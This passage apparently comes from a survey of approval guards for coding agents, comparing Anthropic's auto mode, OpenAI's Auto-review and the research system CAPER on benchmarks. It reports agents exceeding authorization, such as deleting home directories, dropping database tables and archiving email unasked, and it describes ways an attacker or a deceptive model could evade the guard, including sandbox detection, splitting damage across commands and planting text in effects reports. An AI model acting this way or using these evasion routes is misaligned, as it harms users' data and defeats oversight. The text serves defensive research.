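It also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is encouraging, but users chose their own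 modes and may have done so according to the task. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so readers can infer little from them about how common such harm is overall. The comparison would also be skewed if the safety systems flagged sessions in one mode more readily than in the other.

The guard ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and by November its default model was Claude Sonnet 5. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the agent's own model requests, and Claude Code refuses an action if the server returns no verdict on it.

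When Claude Code recognizes an attempt to delete a critical location, such as the user's home directory or the root of the file system, by default it does not leave the decision to the classifier. In a terminal, it prompts the user instead and refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes. Claude Code recognizes these commands by inspecting their text and can miss some forms, so Anthropic also recommends a sandbox.

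### Auto-review and its sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Codex's sandbox determines most of what reaches Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system by default lets Codex write only inside the current project and temporary folders, and gives its commands no network access. Some project folders, including `.git`, are read-only. OpenAI's *Codex サンドボックスの内部* ("Inside the Codex Sandbox") (Bolin, 2026) describes the sandbox as a way for Codex to work in a user's existing environment within limits the user controls.

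In the branch example, Codex could list the local branches without asking for approval. It would have to ask before deleting a local branch, because that changes files in `.git`, and deleting a remote branch would require network access. In auto mode, by contrast, the classifier might allow the local deletion in its fast stage.

An organization can exempt particular commands from review. OpenAI (2026) describes rules from its own use of Codex that let certain read-only commands, such as one for viewing proposed code changes, run outside the sandbox without approval. Its network policy allows familiar domains, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators set the requirements centrally, and employees cannot override them.

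Trębacz and colleagues ran the reviewer, which handles the remaining requests, on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort. It reads the user's messages and the proposed action and, unlike auto mode's classifier, also reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. The tool outputs can help it determine where a file name or an address came from, but they also expose it to planted text. OpenAI notes that the reviewer rarely uses its read-only checks to look up further facts.

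OpenAI's reviewer assesses how risky an action is and how clearly the user authorized it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action needs sufficient authorization from the user and must not match any rule that denies it. The reviewer always refuses critical-risk actions. This resembles Anthropic's division between soft and hard rules, although OpenAI grades actions by risk while Anthropic sorts them into categories. If the review fails for a technical reason or takes too long, the action does not run.

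A refusal comes with an explanation and an instruction not to seek the same result indirectly. Codex stops its current turn after 3 consecutive refusals, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The user can approve a refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

### What OpenAI measured

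Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720, so interruptions fell by a factor of more than 200. The proportions depend on the kind of work and on how an organization has set up its sandbox.

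OpenAI measured false blocks indirectly, using a sample of requests that its employees had approved in March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. Some of the other 0.9% may have been harmful requests that tired employees let through, so the true false-block rate could be lower. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from a different mix of actions, and a guard that reviews only requests to leave a sandbox presumably handles a larger share of unusual actions.

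OpenAI reports recall, the share of harmful actions that its reviewer catches. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, extract secrets or upload data. Recall on injections falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of these additional cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The drop therefore partly reflects disagreement about what should count as harmful.

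The reviewer's recall was 96.1% on a third test, the hard version of MonitoringBench. Each case is a whole sequence of actions, and the reviewer succeeds if it would reject at least one of them. This is much easier than catching every harmful step. A reviewer with only a 28% chance of rejecting each step of a ten-step attack would reject at least one about 96% of the time, if the chances were independent. The test measures whether the reviewer would notice an attack at some point, but an earlier step may already have done damage.

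Auto-review's miss rate of 9.7% on overeager actions can't be compared directly with auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI tested Auto-review on synthetic cases, while Anthropic tested auto mode on cases from real sessions in which an agent had overstepped. OpenAI's post also doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for its figures. In practice, the sandbox also affects the result, because it can stop some harmful actions before they reach the reviewer and lets others run inside it without review.

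Trębacz and colleagues don't expect their guard, or other systems of its kind, to guarantee security, and they don't offer it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. OpenAI has continued to use Auto-review alongside other controls, which its account of how it runs persistent agents lists as sandboxing, separate identities for agents, and monitoring. OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer by early August, so the figures from April may no longer describe it accurately.

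Accidents in July 2026 show how much depends on whether users turn these protections on. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex, most often in full-access mode with both the sandbox and Auto-review off. The model had tried to create a temporary directory by changing the setting that tells programs where the user's home directory is, and had then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The default sandbox would normally have prevented this, because a home directory is usually outside the folders where Codex may write.

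## Approving a command without seeing what it does

A shell command's effects depend on the files and settings present when it runs, but a guard model usually has only the command's text and some of the conversation. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. What `clean` does depends on the project's Makefile, a file that stores commands under short names. In one workspace, `clean` deletes the folder `build/`, which `make` then recreates. In another, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history.

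Auto mode already has a rule against the second outcome. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists "irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session" among the actions that the classifier blocks by default. But the classifier would need the Makefile's contents to apply this rule. If the agent had written the Makefile during the session, the contents would appear in a tool call, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to evaluate code that the agent writes and then runs. If the Makefile was already in the repository, its contents don't appear in any tool call. The agent may read the file first, but auto mode hides tool outputs from the classifier.

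In Codex, the command would probably never reach Auto-review, because it changes only files inside the project. The default sandbox would protect `.git/` but not `src/`.

Problems of this kind occur in ordinary use. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 52 of them, a filter contributed by checking a command's text instead of its effect. In 31, a person received an approval request that did not make the effect clear, such as one to run `python3 setup.py`, which can do anything its author wrote into it. People chose which incidents to post, so these counts don't measure how common the problem is. Most of the filters matched fixed patterns. A model handles unusual wording better, but it has no advantage when the wording is ordinary and the danger is in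 another file.

### Identical input, identical block rates

Suppose a guard receives exactly the same input in both workspaces, and let b be the probability that it blocks when it receives that input. Then

hit rate = P(block | harmful) = b

false-block rate = P(block | harmless) = b.

With 100 workspaces of each kind and b = 0.6, the guard stops about 60 harmful commands and 60 harmless ones. The miss rate and the false-block rate always add up to 1, as they would if a coin toss decided. This is the extreme case of the bound Fei and colleagues proved, in which the distance between the two distributions is zero.

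Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, prove the same limit for any decision rule based on an approval request, including partly random rules. *Cordon* (2026) extends the point to whole histories of an agent's actions.

In practice, harmful versions are rare, which makes blocking costly. If a share π of the commands with this text are harmful, then the harmful share of the blocked commands is

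πb / (πb + (1 − π)b) = π.

The best the guard can do is always block the command or always allow it. If one Makefile in 1,000 is destructive, always blocking stops 999 harmless commands for every harmful one. Blocking makes sense only if πH > (1 − π)F, where π is the probability that the command is harmful, H is how bad the harm would be, and F is how bad a needless block would be. Here, H would have to be more than 999 times F. A designer can use this to set a sensible default, but a one-line rule that matched the command's name would do equally well.

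The argument requires the guard's whole input to be identical, not only the command. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes an agent that uploads a harmless status report, overwrites the report with a confidential inventory, and then runs the same upload command again. A guard that reads only the current command cannot distinguish the two uploads, but one that also reads the earlier commands could if it recognized that the file's contents had changed.

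Approval requests often omit effects that could have been known beforehand. Zhang and colleagues compared 111 requests with what happened when the commands ran, checking for six broad kinds of effect, such as changing a file or using the network. In 40 cases, the request omitted at least one kind. For example, a request to install packages for the web development tool Vite listed running a process, but the installation also triggered a script and wrote a file. General knowledge of what such commands do reduced the number of cases with omissions from 40 to 17, and reading the project's configuration reduced it to 13.

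In a separate test on 17 workflows, Zhang and colleagues fixed predictions before execution, and these covered about 93% of the kinds of effect that occurred. But correctly predicting the kind of effect would not help with `make clean`, because "changes files" describes what the command does in both workspaces, and the guard needs information about which files it changes.

### How CAPER runs a command before approving it

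Wu and colleagues built CAPER, short for "consequence-aware permission", to supply the missing information. It handles each proposed shell command as follows:

1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project.
2. The command runs inside the container with the network off. CAPER holds back the output, so nothing reaches the agent yet.
3. A tracing program records the processes that the command starts, the files it opens and the connections it attempts. CAPER also compares the workspace before and after the run.
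4. CAPER condenses all this into a short effects report. It lists lasting file changes, connection attempts, output, and reads of files that usually hold passwords or keys. For small text files, it includes the changed lines.
5. A separate model, the approver, reads the user's task, the conversation including shortened tool outputs, the command and the report. It allows or blocks the command and gives a reason.
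6. If the approver allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can look for a safer way.

An allowed command runs only once, so the file changes that the approver assessed are the ones that remain.

The fourth step is needed because a raw trace is mostly noise. In the SABER tests, the median trace was 62.5 KB and the median report was 0.9 KB. In one task, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a repository script whose name suggests a routine dependency check. The report showed that the script had read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and had repeatedly tried to make outside connections. The approver blocked the command, although neither the command nor the user's request looked suspicious.

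The added time and expense were small. Snapshots and tracing added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about the same as without a report. The average cost of model calls rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task. For many users, the harder requirement would probably be doing all their work in a container that software can copy and restore.

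### Results on SABER and YoloFS-Ext

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks. In the first, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an agent gets a reasonable request in a workspace where the obvious approach causes harm. Wu and colleagues used the 682 of its 716 tasks that need only a shell. In 275 of these, an attacker has planted instructions in a file or a tool's output. In 174, there is no attacker, but the agent can choose between safe and risky methods. In the other 233, the workspace contains a warning that the agent should notice, for example that the database it is about to reset is in production.

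Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 13 models they tested, caused harm in 54.7% of runs, not counting runs in which it simply failed or refused without good reason.

Wu and colleagues built the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects that Zhong and colleagues had made. In each task, a user asks the agent to run a tool, for instance to format or deploy code. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the user never mentioned. The benchmark has 102 of these tasks, with the damaging code hidden in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts, or a compiled program without its source code. Each has a harmless twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool does no damage, so blocking the tool there counts as a false block.

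Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and gpt-5.6-luna as both CAPER's approver and auto mode's classifier. Their results therefore test auto mode's design and rules with a different model from the one Anthropic uses. Each system attempted each task once.

| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Dangerous tasks in which it blocked the harmful command | Twins in which it blocked the tool |
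| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – | – |
| CARE (fixed rules, plus a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard (a model that scores tool calls for risk) | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS (the agent reviews its own changes) | 21.2% | 35.3% | – | – |
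| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 62.7% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The five guards that judge text blocked harmful commands and their harmless twins at nearly the same rates, almost exactly as the calculation predicts. CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the tool in 1.0% of the twins. Only 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, so the agent seems to have avoided the harmful command in some of them without being stopped.

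The tasks in YoloFS-Ext deliberately hide the harm outside the text, so they were bound to be hard for guards that judge text. The 62.7% for auto mode therefore applies to cases where the text contains no clue, and doesn't measure how often such cases occur in real projects. They may be fairly rare among the failures people notice, since the classifier had recognized the danger in most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

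Oddly, TS-Guard's 94.1% is well above the rate with no approval. TS-Guard blocked 39% of the commands it reviewed on YoloFS-Ext, but rarely the one that did the damage. These blocks may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tools before running them.

CAPER's advantage is smaller but still clear on SABER, where the command or the conversation sometimes contains clues. The 95% intervals are 5.0% to 9.1% for CAPER and 12.2% to 18.0% for auto mode. Wu and colleagues revised the benchmark's scoring after finding errors in it, but the ranking is the same under the original scoring, with rates of 9.0% for CAPER and 16.0% for auto mode.

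CAPER reduced information leaks but not destruction of data. Leaks occurred in 18.5% of the relevant tasks with auto mode and 4.3% with CAPER. For destruction of data, the figures were 13.0% and 14.3%, possibly because a leak usually looks wrong in an effects report, while deleting data is often what the user wants.

CAPER also made the agent more cautious. Compared with running without approval, CAPER lowered the share of SABER tasks the agent completed safely from 57.4% to 48.6% and raised safe refusals from 9.1% to 19.1%. It blocked about 24% of the SABER commands it reviewed, but SABER has no harmless twins, so we can't tell how many of those blocks were needless. The 1.0% rate of needless blocks on YoloFS-Ext counts only the command that runs the tool. CAPER blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks there, and only 102 of those tasks are dangerous, so it must have blocked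 a command in at least five harmless twins.

A user's explicit request can mislead a guard. In one case study, a user asked the agent to run `make migrate` to update a database, but the command also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the user had named the command. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because it deleted data without a backup. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

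### Predicted effects, observed effects and judgement

The row for CAPER inside Claude Code shows what happened when Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with CAPER and kept the agent and the approver's model the same. Harm on YoloFS-Ext fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. But the effects report cannot account for all of this, because CAPER's approver also has different instructions and reads more of the conversation. Wu and colleagues therefore varied what the approver received:

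| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Twins in which it blocked the tool |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| CAPER without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| The command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |
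| Weaker approver, conversation and command | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker approver, with observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

When the approver saw only the command, its verdict depended heavily on how the command looked. Among the harmless twins, it blocked every `./run.sh` and every `./tool` but only 3 of the 52 that used `make go`, though all were equally safe. Showing it the conversation as well reduced harm but increased false blocks, as would happen if it simply blocked commands more readily.

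To write the predicted effects, gpt-5.6-luna read the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep. With these predictions, four dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with eight under CAPER, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins, including every twin with a compiled tool, which the model could not read, and about half of those with readable scripts. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. An approver told that a script probably does nothing else still has a reason to block it, whereas a record of the run would show that no other file changed.

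The weaker approver's results show that seeing a command's effect is not enough to prevent harm. With the report, it blocked far fewer twins (4.9% instead of 53.9%), but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The rise was eight tasks and may be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. Without a report, the weaker model was probably blocking many commands because it had no information about their effects, and this stopped some harmful ones. With a report, it had that information but often failed to identify the effect as damage.

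The amount of detail in the report also matters. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed lines from the report, harm from overwritten files rose from 3 tasks to 10, while harm from deleted files stayed about the same (5 tasks, then 4). A deletion is obvious from a list of files, but an overwritten file appears only as a change in size, which could also come from an ordinary edit.

Stronger models can misjudge visible effects too. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user commits them and shows the agent a summary after each command. They gave Claude Code 11 tasks with hidden side effects. It undid the damage in 8 and accepted the changes in the other 3. In one of those 3, the agent noted that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but took this for a normal part of deployment. The user could still have rejected the changes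 before committing them.

When Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, the agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those 66 ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Wu and colleagues conclude that something outside the agent should judge the changes before they become permanent. The case for judging them that early is convincing, especially for leaks, because nobody can take back a password once it has been sent. The evidence that the judge should be outside the agent is weaker, because GLM-5.3-Flash judged the effects in YoloFS and gpt-5.6-luna judged them in CAPER. CAPER's approver may have done better because it was a different model, not because it was independent.

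The approver that had only the command and the observed effects got the best result in the table, allowing harm in one dangerous task and blocking no twins. In YoloFS-Ext, an unexplained deletion is always wrong, so an approver hardly needs the conversation. Seeing it may even have given other approvers reasons to excuse the damage. Outside such a benchmark, a guard needs to know what the user asked for, because the user may want the same folder deleted.

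A system can also apply fixed rules to the effects of a trial run. Sistla and colleagues' Tether runs each command on a temporary copy of the files and checks what it did against a written policy. Using fixed rules removes the risk that an approver misreads the report. In tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, but it also blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. Its scope excludes attacks that break no rule about where data may go, and Sistla and colleagues accept that no formal rule could stop those without also blocking useful work.

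### What a trial run cannot show

A snapshot can restore files but cannot undo anything that has left the container. *Kairos* makes a similar distinction between effects on stored data, which a system can apply to a private copy, and effects on other parties, which it must hold back. For this reason, CAPER keeps the network off. Its approver can see that `git push --force` tried to contact a server, but not whose work the push would have overwritten.

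Many harmless commands also need the network and would fail in such a trial. Wu and colleagues suggest letting some of them through, such as downloads from package registries, because the downloaded files would stay in the container and disappear with a rollback. But the request would still leave the container and could carry data out. Wu and colleagues also suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder.

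*Kairos* uses placeholders so that an agent can keep working while a decision is pending. If the decision is to refuse, *Kairos* discards the changes to files, but the agent's context may still contain the placeholder for something that never happened.

Tether also cannot trace in detail what happens inside services that run separately from the command, such as a database server or a background process. It can detect that a command is contacting one and block it, which is safe but may stop legitimate work.

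The effects report also covers only one run. A tool may behave differently depending on the date, chance, or the machine, and an attacker could write one that detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful there. An attacker could also split the damage among several commands that each look harmless, or add text meant to influence the approver to a file whose changed lines appear in the report.

Auto mode closes one such route by hiding tool outputs from its classifier, and that last route partly reopens it. CAPER tells its approver to treat everything in the report as evidence and never as instructions, but a model may not always comply. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER, so the 6.7% and 7.8% figures cover only harm that nobody designed to get past it.

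CAPER also covers only shell commands. If the agent uses its file-editing tool, the tool call already shows the change, and CAPER leaves the decision to the software around the agent.

### Repository state in auto mode

Anthropic has adopted a more limited remedy by looking up particular facts before the classifier decides. By default, auto mode blocks commands such as `git reset --hard` on the presumption that they would discard uncommitted changes. This is reasonable if nobody has checked for such changes, but a reset is harmless when there are none. The classifier now receives the output of `git status` before such a command. This output normally lists the changed files, which shows whether there is anything to lose but not how valuable it is.

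According to Anthropic, auto mode also checks where a push or a pull request (a proposal to merge code) would go, and whether that destination is public, private or trusted. A `git push` that is routine for a team's private repository can be a leak if the repository is public.

Without such a check, the classifier has to rely on text. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says the classifier assumes a repository is private unless the repository's address, or something else it can read, indicates otherwise. If the agent runs a command to look up the repository's visibility, the classifier doesn't see the result, but the user can state the visibility in a message. Because the classifier treats a private repository as an acceptable place for confidential material, a wrong assumption could lead it to approve putting that material in a public one.

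These lookups avoid some of the problems of a trial run because they need no container, work for actions that affect a remote server, and add little text that an attacker could have written. Auto mode improved in Apollo's tests after changes that mainly added such facts, which suggests that missing information had caused many of the earlier misses. Anthropic does not report how much each fact contributed.

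These lookups require someone to anticipate each command and decide which fact to look up. This is feasible for Git, which has a small number of well-known destructive commands. But a project's own scripts can do anything, and Anthropic describes no similar lookup for them. When Wu and colleagues tested a version of Claude Code released after these additions, its classifier blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks.

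## Misreading whose permission covers an action

A guard can recognize that an action is dangerous and still allow it, because it mistakes something the user said for permission. Anthropic found this in most of the auto-mode misses it examined. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier accepted this as consent to a force-push. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

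### Who spoke, what they allowed, and what it covers

To decide whether a user authorized an action, a guard has to answer three questions:

- Who gave the permission?
- What did they allow?
- Does that cover this target, on this scale?

Suppose an agent responds to "clean up the PR" by combining twelve small commits into one and proposing a force-push to replace the old ones on the server. The instruction clearly came from the user, but "clean up" could also mean correcting the description or removing leftover debugging code, neither of which needs a force-push. Even a user who wanted the commits combined might not know that a colleague had added work to the same branch, which the force-push could erase. A guard that checks only whether the action relates to the request would allow the force-push.

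An agent can understand what kind of action the user allowed but choose the wrong target. In an incident from Anthropic's log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster. The user had allowed a cancellation, but that job could have belonged to somebody else. An agent can also do more than the user allowed. Anthropic describes an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but tried to grant a role with full administrative control, which auto mode caught.

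According to Anthropic's documentation, its current rules require an approval to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. Each approval covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

The classifier interprets prohibitions more broadly. If the user writes "don't push", it blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, until the user lifts the restriction. The agent cannot lift it by deciding that a condition has been met. This asymmetry makes sense where a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong block, though users will probably have to repeat themselves more often. The 17% miss rate for overeager actions dates from March, so it may not reflect the current rules.

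### Ambiguous and explicit permission

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests shortly after its release. The benchmark has 128 prompts covering four kinds of software-operations work. Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which objects the agent may change, how far the effects may spread, or how much risk is acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's permission (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

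This is partly due to auto mode's design, since 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 actions that the classifier judged, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorized ones and 31.9% of the authorized ones, so its verdicts were practically useless for telling them apart. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. The 81% comes from requests chosen for their ambiguity and is not an estimate for ordinary use.

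Guards can do much better when somebody has written the permission down. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that keep an operation, such as a refund, the same and change only the evidence about permission, such as whether a delegation is active or revoked. A guard that always allows or always blocks gets half the cases wrong.

Two of the eight guards tested, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3.5-27B, made no errors on 160 cases. Qwen3.5-27B is a general-purpose model that had the authorization policy in its prompt. Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, probably because it screens for harmful content and an unauthorized refund contains none.

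The two perfect scorers differed on a harder test of 1,215 requests taken from public examples for two access-control systems. Qwen3.5-27B got 99.1% right. Its only wrong approval let a user view a folder when he owned just one document inside it. gpt-oss-safeguard refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. It denied one woman access to an expense claim she had submitted herself, because it missed the chain of roles that gave her access.

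Jing and colleagues also found that many blocks came from unusable answers rather than judgements. When they asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to list the policy's requirements and its evidence along with its verdict, it gave no usable answer for 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run. Each unusable answer blocked the operation. The model let through only one or two of the 80 forbidden operations, but also only 10 to 13 of the 80 permitted ones.

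Agents themselves also handle explicit decisions well. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 cases each from a simulated shop, where an agent had proposed actions such as cancelling an order. They ran each case twice, once with the user approving the proposal and once with the user rejecting it. None of the 300 rejected actions took place. With only 100 cases per model, the true rate at which any one model carries out rejected actions could still be as high as 3.7%.

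This result looks far better than Ji and colleagues' mainly because the task was easier. The agent had the exact proposed values, including the item and the payment method, and the user's answer referred to those values, so it did not have to work out who had spoken or how far a vague remark extended. It only had to follow the user's decision, whereas auto mode's classifier has to infer whether anyone has made a decision.

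The agents left 7 of the 300 approved tasks unfinished. In one case, an agent carried out one of two approved cancellations and then asked again about the other. In another, the agent reported a price difference and asked for confirmation, which a customer might well want. In a further 3,300 runs with approval, the agents left 68 tasks (about 2%) unfinished.

A clear decision is also useless if the surrounding software ignores it. Deng and colleagues examined 59 public workflows built with the automation tool n8n, and four of them performed the protected action after the user had chosen "Reject". Three never checked the answer, and the fourth recorded a rejection as an approval. In tests with the framework Agno, a user withdrew approval for one bank transfer and approved a different one, but the first transfer still went through. The framework CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved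 actions after a pause, although it had recorded every approval.

### What the guard may read

Auto mode hides tool outputs from its classifier, while OpenAI's reviewer can read the relevant ones. A guard that reads more can check more facts, but the agent and any attacker also have more ways to influence it.

The version of the classifier that read only tool calls had the lowest miss rate in Anthropic's tests. This fits Anthropic's account of the misses, because a classifier that cannot see the user's words cannot mistake them for permission. It also cannot recognize permission that the user did give. Anthropic published no figures for its comparison of inputs, so the size of the differences is unknown.

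Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs tool outputs. If planted text leads an agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the transfer without reading that text, because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent. This argument is convincing when the action would look wrong whatever prompted it, but less so when the action is ordinary and only the target is in doubt, as with the cancelled job. The cluster's output might have shown who owned that job, but the classifier would not have seen it.

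Auto mode handles some of these cases by requiring a target that the classifier can read. For example, it blocks a command that deletes a whole folder if the folder's name is in a variable whose value appears nowhere in the classifier's input. The agent can try again with the full path written out. The classifier's input then shows what the agent will delete, but not where the agent got the path. An organization can supply some of the missing facts by having its own software attach notes to tool results, such as a note naming a job's owner. Software that tracks the origin of every value would supply such facts more generally.

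OpenAI's reviewer could find the job's owner in the cluster's output. But an attacker who could write to that output could falsely claim there that the user had agreed to the cancellation, and the reviewer would read that too. Neither company's approach is obviously better. Hiding outputs from the reviewer seems preferable when strangers write much of what the agent reads, and showing them seems preferable when most of the risk comes from the agent picking the wrong target.

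The guard can also lose a restriction that the user stated. Auto mode's classifier rereads the conversation at each check instead of storing restrictions such as "don't push" as rules, so a restriction can disappear when a summary replaces the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule when a user needs a guarantee.

### Hand-offs between agents

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents. Its instructions take the place of the user's message in their sessions.

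Suppose a user asks only why a website's latest release is failing, but the orchestrator tells a second agent to restore the previous release on the live site. In the second agent's session, that instruction specifies both the action and its target, which is what auto mode requires of a user's explicit approval.

Auto mode reviews the task before the second agent starts, which is meant to catch this. It then applies the same rules to both agents' actions and ignores any permission mode set in the second agent's configuration. The classifier also reviews messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them.

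The check at delegation is useful, but it can evaluate only a description of the work. An instruction to "get the release working" might pass because it resembles the user's request, but it would leave the second agent to choose the method. In the earlier example of the inbox and the invoices, the orchestrator's instruction was harmful because it didn't mention that the user had asked only for a summary.

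Hand-offs between agents can also lose permission that the user gave. Deng and colleagues had agents pass approved banking work to a specialist agent. With Claude Haiku 5.5, approved work remained undone in 7 of 16 runs, compared with one run for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and none for GPT-6.1-Sol. The test procedure differed between models, so these numbers are not a fair ranking.

One possible remedy is for each sender to sign its messages, so that nobody can pass off a stranger's text as a colleague's. Leong (2026) tested this in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, using stored records that carried a code computed from a secret key. The software rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, out of date, reused or unsigned, as it was designed to do.

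Leong then tested validly signed records whose text asked for file deletions. The software held a token that permitted deletions in one folder. It stopped all 83 attempts to delete something outside that folder, but the agent deleted files in 31 of the 42 trials where the text named a target inside it. The signature was genuine and the token covered the folder, but nobody with the right to decide had asked for the deletion.

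Leong concludes that a signature shows who signed a record, not whether its contents carry authority. If a mail program signed every message it stored, for example, its signature on a stranger's request would correctly show that the request had come through the mail program, but would not give the stranger any authority. Signing therefore helps a guard establish who passed a text on, but the guard still has to find out who wrote it and what that person may allow.

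### Exceeding permission without an attacker

Agents often exceed their permission even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured this with AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases. In their example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional messages. She has lost nothing important, but she asked only for suggestions.

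Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and specific actions that would exceed it. The agent can take either the permitted or the forbidden route in the test environment, and no guard blocks it. A simulated user answers any questions the agent asks. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, totaling 6,864 runs, and had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judge each run.

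Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. The tasks put agents under pressure by design, so ordinary use may produce a lower rate. But the judge checked only for the actions listed for each task and would have missed any others.

| Runs compared | Share exceeding the user's authorization |
| :- | :- |
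| Tasks with ordinary pressure | 23.5% |
| Matching tasks with planted malicious text | 17.6% |
| Tasks where exceeding permission causes direct harm | 17.9% |
| Matching tasks without direct harm | 20.8% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Agent consulted the user before completing the task | 14.0% |
| Agent did not | 21.6% |

Ordinary pressure includes vague or outdated instructions and people without authority who make an action sound reasonable. The higher rate under such pressure supports Anthropic's decision to tune auto mode mainly for overeager actions and honest mistakes. More reasoning made no difference overall. The difference between tasks with and without direct harm could be due to chance.

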